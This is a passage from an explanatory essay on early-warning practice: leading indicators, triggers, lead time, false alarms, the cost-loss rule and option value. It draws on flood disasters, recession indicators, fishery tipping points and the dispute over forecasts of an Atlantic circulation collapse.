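# Anticipating consequential future states: leading indicators and options prepared in advance

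## Indicators, lead time and prepared options: the basic ideas

Anticipation, as planners use the word, means watching for signs of a coming change, deciding beforehand which sign will trigger action, and preparing that action in advance. People do this for consequential states, which are conditions that matter a great deal once they hold and leave too little time for a response that starts only then. Examples include floods, recessions, epidemics, surprise attacks, and the arrival of an AI system that could help a novice make a weapon. Flood services, economists and armed forces have done this work for decades, and AI developers took it up around 2023.

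Suppose that a river gauge stands upstream of an imaginary town, and that a flood crest takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the first houses. Someone who reads the gauge at noon knows something about how high the river will be at those houses at six that evening. Real flood warning services work in much the same way. According to the Associated Programme on Flood Management's *Flood Forecasting & Early Warning*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization and the Global Water Partnership, early warning depends on comparing the level at an upstream point with the level that follows at the place at risk, and on knowing how long a peak takes to get there.

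### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before the state of interest arrives. For the town, rainfall in the hills and the height of the upstream gauge are leading indicators. The water level at the town bridge is a coincident indicator, since it changes as the flood arrives. Insurance claims are a lagging indicator, since they rise in the weeks afterwards. They come too late to help anyone decide whether to evacuate, but they show how bad the flood was, and grading the warnings later requires some such record.

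The terms "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. In the late summer of 1937, with the US economy sliding back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, which statistics would best show when the slump was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks. Moore (1983) tells this story in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* and then tests a successor list that he drew up in 1950 from records ending in 1938. Its eight leading series include new orders for durable goods, share prices and the length of the factory working week. Its coincident series include employment and industrial production, and its lagging series include bank rates on business loans.

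Moore checked the list against the six US recessions between 1948 and 1975, using data that had played no part in his choice of the series. At business-cycle peaks, 89 per cent of the leading series' timings were early, compared with 80 per cent in the older data. But the length of the lead varied widely. The series turned down 12 months before a peak on average, but 21 months before in 1957 and 6 months before in 1973, so a finance minister who trusted the signal would still not have known whether the peak was six months or nearly two years away.

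Indicators can also stop working. An indicator leads because some process connects it to the later state, and when that process changes, the lead can vanish even though the figures are still published every month. Mitchell and Burns included inner tube production among their indicators, and it was a good guide to car sales and tyre repairs until manufacturers introduced the tubeless tyre.

### The chain from indicator to action

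Every working system of this kind links an indicator to a trigger, a prepared option, and a party with authority to use that option. A trigger is the value of the indicator at which a named party is to take a named action. A prepared option is a response for which someone has arranged the money, authority, people or equipment beforehand, so that they can use it quickly or leave it unused. In the imaginary town, when the upstream gauge reaches four metres, the duty officer sounds the sirens and sends buses, which the town has already hired, to the low streets.

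Flood agencies divide the warning chain differently. *Early warning system*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, dissemination of warnings, and preparedness to respond. The Associated Programme on Flood Management counts seven components between the data source and the action. Both organizations say that a failure in one part can make the whole system fail. There are examples of failure in most of these parts from recent floods.

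A prepared option needs a trigger, meaning a settled rule for using it. Kerr County, Texas, still lacked one for its flood sirens in 2026. The county installed the sirens after a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people there in July 2025. According to Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, the plan for activating them was still a "work in progress".

In the German floods of July 2021, many people who received warnings had no response ready. *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit states, where 184 people died. About a third of respondents had received no warning. Of those who had, 85 per cent did not expect very severe flooding and 46 per cent said they did not know how to protect themselves. The true picture could well be worse than these figures,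 because the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and reached few very old people, while the elderly made up a disproportionate share of the dead.

Authority is the link planners most easily take for granted, and it failed in Kerr County on the night of the flood. Scripps News, citing a federal inquiry, reports that forecasters called the county's emergency management coordinator and the sheriff's office several times between 3:38 and 4:42 a.m. without success. The coordinator later told lawmakers he had been at home ill. The county's top elected official was asleep and said he woke at 5:00, 5:30 or 6:00 a.m. (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The river at Hunt, a community in the county, crested at 5:10 a.m.

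### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the arrival of the state. Response time is the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out. The system works only if lead time is longer:

lead time > time to decide + time to carry out

The flood crest takes six hours to reach the imaginary town. If reading the gauge and preparing a forecast take an hour, five hours of lead time remain. The duty officer needs one hour to decide and evacuation takes three, so the town has an hour to spare. If the officer takes two hours longer to decide, the buses will still be evacuating people when the crest arrives, even though the gauge, the forecast and the buses all worked as well as before. The Associated Programme on Flood Management therefore bases the lead time a service must provide on the minimum people need for effective action, which may be days on a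 large river.

The word "usable" matters in the definition because people can't act on a warning until they receive it. The US National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the area around Hunt at 1:14 a.m., an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage there. The agency's goal is 65 minutes. Kerrville, nine and a half miles downstream, had an effective lead time of 26 minutes. These estimates, which Scripps News took from the same inquiry, are measured from when the warning was issued, but an official who was asleep until five had no usable lead time.

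Deciding whether to act can take much longer than acting. In Valencia, Spain, on 29 October 2024, the regional authorities sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after a ravine had burst its banks and flooded the streets. According to the investigating judge's reconstruction, set out in Ferrer's *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (2026), a deputy director of emergencies read the coordinating committee a draft alert at 5:45 p.m. that told people to get to high ground immediately. The committee did not adopt it and adjourned at six to think over the options. Further drafts and doubts about the legality of ordering people to stay indoors took up the next two hours. Once the decision was made, a technician working from home needed 2 minutes and 36 seconds to cancel one message and to validate and send another. On those figures, the decision took almost all of the nearly two and a half hours between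 the 5:45 draft and the alert. This is one judge's account in an open case. The flood killed 233 people, and Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that the court has still not settled who, if anyone, bears criminal responsibility.

A service can gain lead time by acting on earlier signs, but it loses accuracy. *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on flood warning, illustrates this tradeoff with two extremes. A forecast made from current stream levels half an hour before a flood can be very accurate but is almost worthless, while a forecast that a small stream will flood tomorrow leaves plenty of time but is probably wrong. The letter recommends automating data collection and processing, which saves time without reducing accuracy, and settling in advance who does what, which shortens the decision.

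Another remedy is to use several triggers. Training material from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, describes the American system as "Ready, Set, Go". An outlook is issued days ahead for those who need a long time to prepare. A watch follows when a flood is more likely but its place and timing remain uncertain, and a warning when it is imminent or under way. People take more demanding action at each step, as the evidence improves. A campsite owner might check the phone list at the outlook, post a night guard at the watch, and move the children at the warning.

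### Hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences

A warning can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. That gives four outcomes.

| | The state arrives within the stated period | The state does not arrive within it |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in time** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning in time** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning after which the state does not arrive within the specified period, and a miss is an arrival without a warning in time. Both definitions need a time period. A warning that "the river will flood", with no date, can never be a false alarm, but it is also not useful.

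Moore's data fill in much of the table. He combined his eight leading series into one index, which fell in all six recessions between 1948 and 1975, and also in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, when there was no recession. If any fall during a recession counts as a hit, the index had six hits, three false alarms and no misses. If it must turn down before the economy peaks, it had five hits and one miss, because it turned down four months after the peak of November 1973. The three false alarms could count as useful warnings for someone interested in slowdowns rather than recessions, since growth slowed in all three periods. There is no natural way to count correct silences, and an analyst who scores every quiet month as a success can make almost any warning system look excellent.

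Lowering the trigger misses fewer floods but causes more false alarms. Suppose the imaginary town has records of 100 storms, of which 10 flooded it. The upstream gauge passed four metres in 7 of the 10 floods and in 3 of the 90 harmless storms. It passed three metres in 9 of the floods and in 20 of the harmless storms. Lowering the trigger from four metres to three therefore cuts the misses from 3 to 1 and raises the false alarms from 3 to 20. No trigger height avoids both errors, because some harmless storms push the gauge higher than some dangerous ones do. Reducing both together requires a better indicator, perhaps one that combines soil wetness with river height. For any given indicator, where to set the trigger depends on how much harm a needless evacuation does compared with a flood without an evacuation.

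Moore found a similar trade-off between kinds of indicator. In the years after 1948, his leading series skipped 6 per cent of the turns in the business cycle, while the lagging series skipped 27 per cent. But the more sensitive leading series also had more movements that matched no turn in the economy.

Forecasters in Texas made a choice of this sort before the 2025 flood. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not set off mobile phones. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) records that the forecast office responsible for the county decided to put a higher damage label on all its flash flood warnings so that phones would always sound. There is a good case for that in a region prone to flash floods, but people who are woken too often for nothing may switch the alerts off, which US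 phones allow. The Associated Programme on Flood Management also warns that communities stop responding to forecasts that prove inaccurate. A false alarm this year may therefore cause a miss in a later year, when the warning is issued on time but nobody moves.

### Predicting the future or adapting to it

The town could instead work out how high the river is likely to rise, build a levee to that height, and do without gauges and sirens. This is planning by prediction, which means estimating the most likely future, or a range of probabilities, and preparing for that. Flood engineers commonly design for a 1-in-100-year flood in cities with key infrastructure, a 1-in-50-year flood in smaller centres and a 1-in-20-year flood on farmland. One advantage of a levee over a warning system is that it doesn't rely on a chain of people to act, so it works even at three in the morning when every official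 is asleep.

Its weakness is that someone has to get the estimate right. If the climate shifts, or the records are short, the 100-year flood may come every 20 years. The difficulty is greatest under deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would yield them. Planners who monitor and adapt ask for less knowledge at the start. They might build a modest levee now, buy the strip of land behind it so that the town can raise it later, and name in advance the signpost that would call for the work. A signpost is an observable development, named beforehand, which shows that an assumption of a plan is failing or that a different future is arriving: here, perhaps, three floods in ten years above a height that the design treats as rare. (When planners map out a series of such steps, they call them adaptive pathways.)

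A town that plans to adapt pays for land it may never use, and someone must keep checking the signpost through decades in which nothing happens. Above all, adapting fails when raising the levee takes longer than the time between the warning sign and the flood. Most river towns sensibly use both prediction and monitoring. Prediction suits hazards with long, stable records, or protections that take too many years to build after a sign appears, while monitoring suits cases where the probabilities are disputed but the signs appear early enough to act.

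### Where the practices came from, and the evidence on them

Germany has had flood warning systems since the 1880s, as Thieken and colleagues note, and economists drew up their lists of indicators in the 1930s. Military warning took its present form after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when American intelligence services began listing the preparations an enemy would have to make before a surprise attack. Scenario work began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, where Herman Kahn wrote out possible courses of a nuclear war. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the 1960s. These traditions developed largely separately, so the evidence for them is mixed.

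Theory can show when acting on a warning is worthwhile, given stated costs and probabilities, but its conclusions are only as reliable as those inputs. Statistical tests count hits and false alarms in past data. They need many occurrences of the state, and they overstate an indicator's accuracy if the researcher chose it already knowing the outcomes, which is why Moore tested his list on later recessions. Engineering operating records cover thousands of inspections and small faults, so they can show whether routine monitoring catches problems, but they contain few of the catastrophes that matter most. Case histories show in detail which step between warning and action failed. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators write up disasters but seldom uneventful periods or false alarms. Controlled trials, in which relief agencies help some households before a flood and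 compare them with others, come closest to proving that early action does good, but only for the hazards and places in the trial. Long-range plans in use show that an organisation can keep such a scheme running, though many have not yet reached a trigger.

The material on advanced AI is thinner. It consists of measurements, forecasts, proposals and a short record of what developers and governments have done, but its terms fit the same chain. One indicator is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. An if-then commitment is a published promise to take a given measure if an AI system reaches a given threshold, so it names the trigger,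 the response and the party bound to act. Forecasters can check warnings of recessions and floods against past events, because the United States has had a dozen recessions since 1948 and rivers flood every year. The gravest outcomes that people fear from AI, such as a lasting loss of human control, have never happened, so nobody can yet fill in the table of hits and misses for them.

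## Theory: when to act on a warning and when to pay for an option

The duty officer in the imaginary town has a reading from the upstream gauge and must decide whether to send the buses. Evacuating costs the same whether or not the river floods. Staying put leads to a large loss if the river floods and none if it doesn't. Since the 1950s meteorologists have had a simple rule for this choice that requires only a probability, a cost and a loss.

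### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the state occurs and nobody has acted, and p the probability that it occurs. Suppose for now that acting prevents the whole loss.

| | The state arrives | The state does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C | C |
| **Do not act** | L | 0 |

Acting costs C either way. Not acting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. So acting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or

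p > C/L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the user should take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10 per cent. Someone whose precaution costs half the loss should wait for a probability above 50 per cent. The two users can therefore both be right to act differently on the same forecast. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) used this ratio of cost to loss (C/L) to describe every potential user of a weather forecast when they compared an ensemble, a set of model runs with small differences between them, with a single run. Each user can compare the probability from an ensemble with their own ratio, whereas a single run gives every user the same answer.

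A warning has value only if it could change what somebody does. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), which deals with climate tipping points (thresholds past which a system changes abruptly), gives the example of an action that costs nothing and can only help. People should take that action with or without a warning. A warning is also worthless when acting would cost more than the loss it would prevent, because then people should never act.

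The town can also use the rule to set its trigger. Of its 100 recorded storms, 10 took the gauge past four metres, and 7 of those (70 per cent) became floods. Another 19 peaked between three and four metres, and 2 of those (10.5 per cent) became floods. If a needless evacuation does less than 10.5 per cent of the harm of a flood without an evacuation, the officer should send the buses at three metres. If it does between 10.5 and 70 per cent of that harm, four metres is the better trigger.

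Adding up the costs gives the same answer. In the method used by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, every hit and every false alarm costs C, and every miss costs L. With C at 10 and L at 100, the four-metre trigger costs the town 400 over the hundred storms and the three-metre trigger costs 390. Without a gauge, the town would pay 1,000 whether it evacuated for every storm or for none. A perfect forecast would cut that to 100, so either trigger captures about two-thirds of the possible saving. By CAWCR's measure, a forecast is worth most to a user whose C/L equals the usual frequency of the event, as it does here, because without the forecast that user has no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

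All of this minimises average cost, which makes sense for a town that faces a hundred storms. It makes less sense for a future state that can occur only once, or for a town that one flood would bankrupt. A town in that position can still use the rule, but should set L higher than the repair bill.

### When action averts only part of the loss

Evacuation saves people and leaves the houses to the river. Suppose that acting averts only a fraction r of the loss. Acting then costs C plus whatever damage remains, which is p(1 − r)L on average, and it is the better choice when

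p > C/(rL)

Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss a flood would cause. If it averts half the loss, it is worth taking when the probability of a flood is above 20 per cent. If it averts only a tenth of the loss, it never saves money, even when the flood is certain.

Lead time enters the rule through r. If an officer waits for a surer forecast, p rises, but the evacuation starts later and averts less of the loss, so r falls. Evacuating is worthwhile only if the product of p and r exceeds C/L. Suppose that six hours ahead the chance of a flood is 30 per cent and evacuation would avert 90 per cent of the loss, while one hour ahead the chance is 90 per cent and evacuation would avert only 20 per cent. The products are 0.27 and 0.18. If C/L is 0.2, the officer should evacuate on the early forecast, and evacuating is no longer worthwhile by the time the surer one arrives.

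People who ignore warnings complicate the sum less than one might expect. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that someone acts when warned, so that the expected cost after a warning is

qC + (1 − q)pL

Those who stay at home pay nothing for precautions and avert nothing, so for any single warning the break-even probability is still C/L. But if the town pays for the buses however many people board them, it spends all of C to avert only a share q of the loss, and the break-even probability rises to C/(qL). A town that expects false alarms to reduce q the next time also has a reason to set the trigger higher than it would based on today's costs alone.

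### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

So far, the officer has had to act now or not at all. Planners with more time can also wait and learn more before they commit, and two 1974 papers put a value on doing so. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris and the public forests in its path.

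*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the argument in its simplest form. A landowner chooses in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what each use is worth at the start of the second period.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the land is a valley, and that development would be worth 60 in the second period. The preserved valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, which is 50 on average. An analyst who works with averages compares 60 with 50 and recommends building, and building at once if the first period would bring in any income. But an owner who waits will know the answer before choosing. If the valley proves to be worth 100 the owner keeps it, and if it proves worthless the owner builds and gets 60. The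 average of those two results is 80. The extra 20 is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The difference can never be negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the outcome does at least as well as someone who had to choose based on the average. Building in the first period makes sense only if it earns more than 20 in that period. None of this requires the owner to dislike risk. Henry similarly concluded that even risk-neutral decision makers will take irreversible steps too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used averages in this way.

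Business investment often has the same structure. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm usually cannot get its money back and can usually delay. In their 1994 book, he and Avinash Dixit model a firm deciding whether to build a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Suppose that the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 today, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and next year the price will move permanently to either 150 or 50 with equal chances. (These numbers are invented too.) Building now brings in an expected 1,100 in present value, a profit of 100, so it passes the textbook test for investing. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises, for a profit of 650. Half of 650, discounted by a year, is 295. This is more than the 100 from building now, so the firm should wait, even though it gives up a year of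 sales.

Fisher argued that the two option values are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who has chosen to preserve, while the Dixit–Pindyck version measures the net gain from preserving. If early development of the valley would have earned 5, the environmental value is still 20 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 15. A planner deciding whether to wait needs the net figure, because using the gross one will mean waiting too long.

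In the valley and factory examples, the action was irreversible, so waiting kept the choice open. When the damage is irreversible, the same reasoning favours acting early. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis notes that both kinds of irreversibility can be present at once. Money spent on a fishing fleet is largely unrecoverable because the boats have few other uses, but a fish stock may not recover from a collapse either. A regulator who limits the catch this year can lift the limit if the stock turns out to be healthy, but may be unable to restore a fragile stock that collapses while the regulator waits.

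A third requirement, which the OECD also stresses, is that delay must bring new information. If the first clear evidence will come only when the anticipated state arrives, waiting has drawbacks and no option value.

The best first step is often a small one that leaves the large decision for later. *Information Gains of the Policy Maker* (Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, 2000) compares an irreversible motorway with a flexible rail project that let the government put off the motorway decision. Keeping houses off the strip of land behind the town's levee also lets the town decide later, because it can't easily get the land back once someone builds there.

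Economists still disagree about how general the result is. It holds for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build the factory. But Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when a firm is choosing how much to build, better prospects of learning can lead it to commit more at the start. In one of his examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers once it does. The prospect of learning the price can make it buy fewer machines or more, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that earlier writers had defined the effect too narrowly. On their definition, it holds if better information moves the first choice towards whatever leaves the most freedom later, which for some firms could mean buying more machines. They regard the remaining exceptions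 as rather special and probably of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

The safest conclusion for a planner is that decisions should account for the value of flexibility. Doing less now is one way to gain flexibility, but it is sometimes the wrong way.

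### A worked example

Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of arriving and causes a loss of 100 if people are unprepared. Full preparation costs 20 and averts the whole loss. The ratio C/L is 0.2, which is higher than the probability, so preparing is not worthwhile under the cost-loss rule. Doing nothing costs 10 on average, compared with 20 for preparing.

An option is also available. It costs 2 today, perhaps for a signed contract and a trained crew, and makes it possible to complete the preparation later for a further 20. Without the option, there would not be time to complete the preparation later. A signal fires in 80 per cent of the cases in which the state is coming and in 10 per cent of the others.

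The signal fires with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17 per cent. When it fires, the chance of the state rises from 10 to 47 per cent, well above the 20 per cent threshold, so finishing is worthwhile. When it does not fire, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent and the owner should leave the option unused. The expected costs are as follows.

| | Paid today | Finishing after a signal | Loss when unprepared | Total |
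|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Prepare now** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Option, signal in time** | 2 | 3.4 | 2 | 7.4 |
| **Option, half of true signals too late** | 2 | 3.4 | 6 | 11.4 |

The option is the best choice, at 7.4, even though more than half of the signals are false alarms and an owner who uses it pays 22 for what would have cost 20 today. It would still be worth buying at any price up to 4.6.

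The last row has the same signal with the same hit rate, but half of the true signals arrive too late for anyone to finish acting on them. In those cases the owner pays the 20 and also loses the 100, so the option costs more than doing nothing. Even if the owner recognises late signals and saves the 20, the total only falls to 10.6, which is still more than doing nothing costs. The option stops being worthwhile once about a third of the true signals are late. Scoring the signal by hits and false alarms alone would show no difference between the last two rows. Aid agencies face the same calculation when they choose which forecast should trigger the release of money before a flood.

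With everything else fixed, the option is the cheapest course for any probability between about 6 and 47 per cent, not just the 10 per cent assumed. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it to prepare at once. If half of the true signals are late, the range shrinks to between 15 and 22 per cent. People who disagree widely about the odds can therefore still find the option worthwhile, but only if the signal usually arrives in time.

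### What a manager learns from silence

In the worked example, the owner's actions don't affect the chance that the state occurs. But the amount that fishery managers catch affects whether the stock collapses. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a warning system for managers in this position.

The manager in the model knows that a tipping point exists but has only a belief about where it might lie. A larger catch brings more income and more risk. In the University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, the manager first chooses a catch. A scientific agency then watches how the fish population responds and calculates a tipping indicator, a number that rises as the system nears the tipping point. One candidate is autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one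 before. If the indicator exceeds a trigger value, the agency sends a warning; otherwise it sends nothing. In either case, the manager updates the belief about the tipping point and chooses the next catch.

The first result, which is reassuring, is that a manager who has such a system starts more cautiously. Much as with the valley, evidence is on its way, so it makes sense to go gently until it arrives. If a warning then comes, it confirms that caution was right.

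If the indicator would probably have risen near the tipping point but has not, the tipping point is probably further away. The manager can then reasonably increase the catch, and may increase it more than a manager without a warning system would. Diekert and colleagues find that in some circumstances this makes the overall risk of tipping higher than it would be without the system.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the catch at which the stock collapses is equally likely to be any whole thousand from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the stock has survived a catch of 4,000. The tipping point must then be at one of the six higher levels. Raising the catch to 6,000 would cause a collapse if the tipping point is at 5,000 or 6,000, a one-in-three chance. A manager who accepts risks of up to 15 per cent stays at 4,000, and the stock is safe.

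Suppose that manager has an indicator that detects a tipping point within the next 2,000 tonnes three times out of four and never gives a false alarm. If it gives no warning, the chance that 6,000 tonnes is too much drops from 33 to 11 per cent. That is below the manager's limit, so the manager raises the catch. Before anyone reads the indicator, the chance that it will miss a nearby tipping point and the stock will collapse is one in twelve, compared with zero if the manager had no indicator.

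A bolder manager, who accepts risks of up to 40 per cent, would have gone to 6,000 even without the indicator. For this manager, the indicator cuts the chance of collapse from one in three to one in twelve. Whether a warning system makes a fishery safer depends partly on what the manager would have done without it. In a companion paper, *Early warning systems*, Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) likewise find that a system's best design and its value depend on the size of the damage and the decision maker's attitude to risk.

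In return for the extra risk, the cautious manager usually ends up with more fish. Diekert and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the trigger: the value that adds most to income differs from the value that reduces risk most, and a sensible trigger lies between the two. The exact choice is a matter of preference. An agency that cares only about preventing collapse and a fleet that cares mainly about income should therefore expect to disagree about the trigger even when they agree on the science.

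There are two reasons to be careful about applying the result elsewhere. First, the model assumes that the manager's own choices cause the tipping, but in many systems other forces contribute or people have weaker control. The University of Augsburg leaves such cases to later research. Second, the model is theoretical and describes ideal managers. Real managers might take more risk after seeing no warning than the model justifies, or might ignore the absence of a warning. There is little practice to compare the model with, because management has yet to make direct use of these signals, as *Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, says.

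The agency can measure the indicator only while the system is under stress, so it can find out where the danger lies only by moving towards it. A manager learns little without raising the catch, but raising it in large steps may push the system past the tipping point between two readings. This problem matters well beyond fisheries.

### What theory cannot supply

Every result above depends on a probability and a loss that somebody else has to provide. The loss is often harder to estimate, since a public forest or a drowned town has no market price. In the worked example, changing only the loss changes the best choice. Doing nothing is cheapest at a loss of 50, and the option is best between about 68 and 730. At 1,000, it is best to prepare now, because the 2 per cent chance that the state arrives without a signal carries an expected loss of 20.

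So for the very worst states, even a good warning signal may not justify postponing preparation. But if someone declares a loss to be infinite, the cost-loss rule calls for any precaution against it, however expensive, at any probability above zero. The same applies to every other danger with an infinite loss, and no budget could cover them all.

The third input is the signal's reliability, which has to be estimated from past cases. In the example, the option is better than doing nothing as long as the signal catches at least 48 per cent of true cases. Suppose that the state has arrived five times and the signal fired before four of them. The hit rate is 80 per cent, but by the usual statistical standard five cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. That range extends well below 48 per cent, so the record can't show whether the option is worth buying. Even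 a long record helps only if the system still works as it used to, and *From trends to optimized forecasts* lists that among the assumptions an analyst must make before judging a warning's skill. Reliability also depends on how the state arrives. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) concentrates on systems under slowly changing pressure with little random disturbance, but a system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, or because of one large shock.

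People who can't agree on a probability can still use the formula to find out whether their disagreement affects the decision. In the example, a planner who puts the chance at 8 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should both buy the option. If the second planner put it at 60 per cent, the two should make different choices, and they couldn't use the formula to determine whose estimate is right. Long-range planners have developed methods for such cases that don't require agreed probabilities.

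## Statistical tests of warning signals in climate, ecology and economics

Researchers have to estimate a signal's hit rate from past cases. Climate scientists and ecologists look for a general sign that a system is losing stability, which they hope will work even for a collapse that nobody has seen before. Economists track particular quantities, such as interest rates and bank lending, and compare them with past recessions and financial crises.

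### Critical slowing down

Many systems, such as lakes, forests and ocean currents, recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The system behaves like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge, and once one side has flattened completely, it rolls away.

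Let y be the system's distance from its resting state and α its recovery rate. The disturbance shrinks at the rate αy, so after an interval Δt a fraction exp(−αΔt) of it remains. Someone who measures the system at regular intervals will therefore find that each reading is a fixed share of the last one plus a new random shock:

next reading = φ × this reading + shock, where φ = exp(−αΔt)

φ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the indicator suggested for the fishery. As α falls to 0, φ rises to 1. The variance also rises, because the effects of old shocks remain when new ones arrive. If the shocks stay the same size, the variance is proportional to 1/α. Here are some invented figures for a system measured once a month.

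| Recovery rate α (per month) | Autocorrelation φ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.4 months | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 6.9 months | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 35 months | 25 |

A single value of φ means little because it depends on how often one measures. In *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2018) start with a stable model that has a recovery rate of 2. When they sample it every 0.01 units of time, its autocorrelation is also 0.98. Analysts therefore look for a rise in φ and the variance. They remove the long-term trend from a record, calculate both in a moving window, and test whether chance could explain the increase.

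To get a date, they must also extrapolate, and the result depends on the type of tipping point. In a fold, the type that most studies assume, the stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. If the pressure on the system grows steadily, α² then falls linearly. In a Hopf bifurcation, where growing oscillations destroy the stable state, α itself falls linearly. If α has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3 over fifty years, the first rule puts the tipping point 64 years ahead and the second puts it 150 years ahead. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that several simple models of the Atlantic circulation contain a Hopf bifurcation, so the second rule may apply there.

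### Four assumptions, and two ways to tip without warning

*From trends to optimized forecasts* sets out four assumptions behind this method:

1. The system tips because a slow change carries it past a point where a stable equilibrium loses its stability.
2. The random disturbances are simple in structure, and small enough for the straight-line approximation above to hold.
3. The record is long, accurate and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate.
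4. The system is close enough to the tipping point for the standard equations to apply, and the pressure on it changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

It is often unclear how anyone could check whether a real system meets them.

Noise-induced tipping breaks the second assumption. A large enough shock can throw the ball out of a bowl that is as deep as ever, so there is no slowing down to detect. Ritchie and Sieber mention an earlier study whose researchers found no rise in variance before the abrupt climate swings of the last ice age, and took that as evidence that random shocks had caused them. Even where a bowl is getting shallower, the risk of an early escape grows as the tipping point approaches, and a shock eventually becomes likely to tip the system before analysts have collected enough data to see the trend.

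Rate-induced tipping breaks the first and fourth. The bowl keeps its shape but slides along the table, and if it moves too fast, the ball climbs the side and falls out. In one model, peat soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature but suddenly releases its carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the bowl was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. The ball's most likely time of escape also came late, so both indicators rose before it, but only shortly before.

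The indicators can also give false alarms in such cases. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) applies them to a simple model of the Atlantic circulation under fast change and finds that they tend to flag runs that never tip. Its own method, which accounts for the changing pressure, does better. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) combines all the causes of tipping in one simulation and extracts 50,000 runs that collapse. Two hundred years before the collapse, the standard indicators could not distinguish these runs from those that did not collapse.

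### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely change the climate around the North Atlantic. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used critical slowing down to estimate when the circulation might collapse.

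Instruments have measured the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. They subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans to isolate the part that reflects the circulation. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in 50-year windows, both rose above their earlier range around 1970. The Ditlevsens then assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold bifurcation and that the pressure on it had grown at a constant rate since 1924. Their best estimate for the tipping point is 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109.

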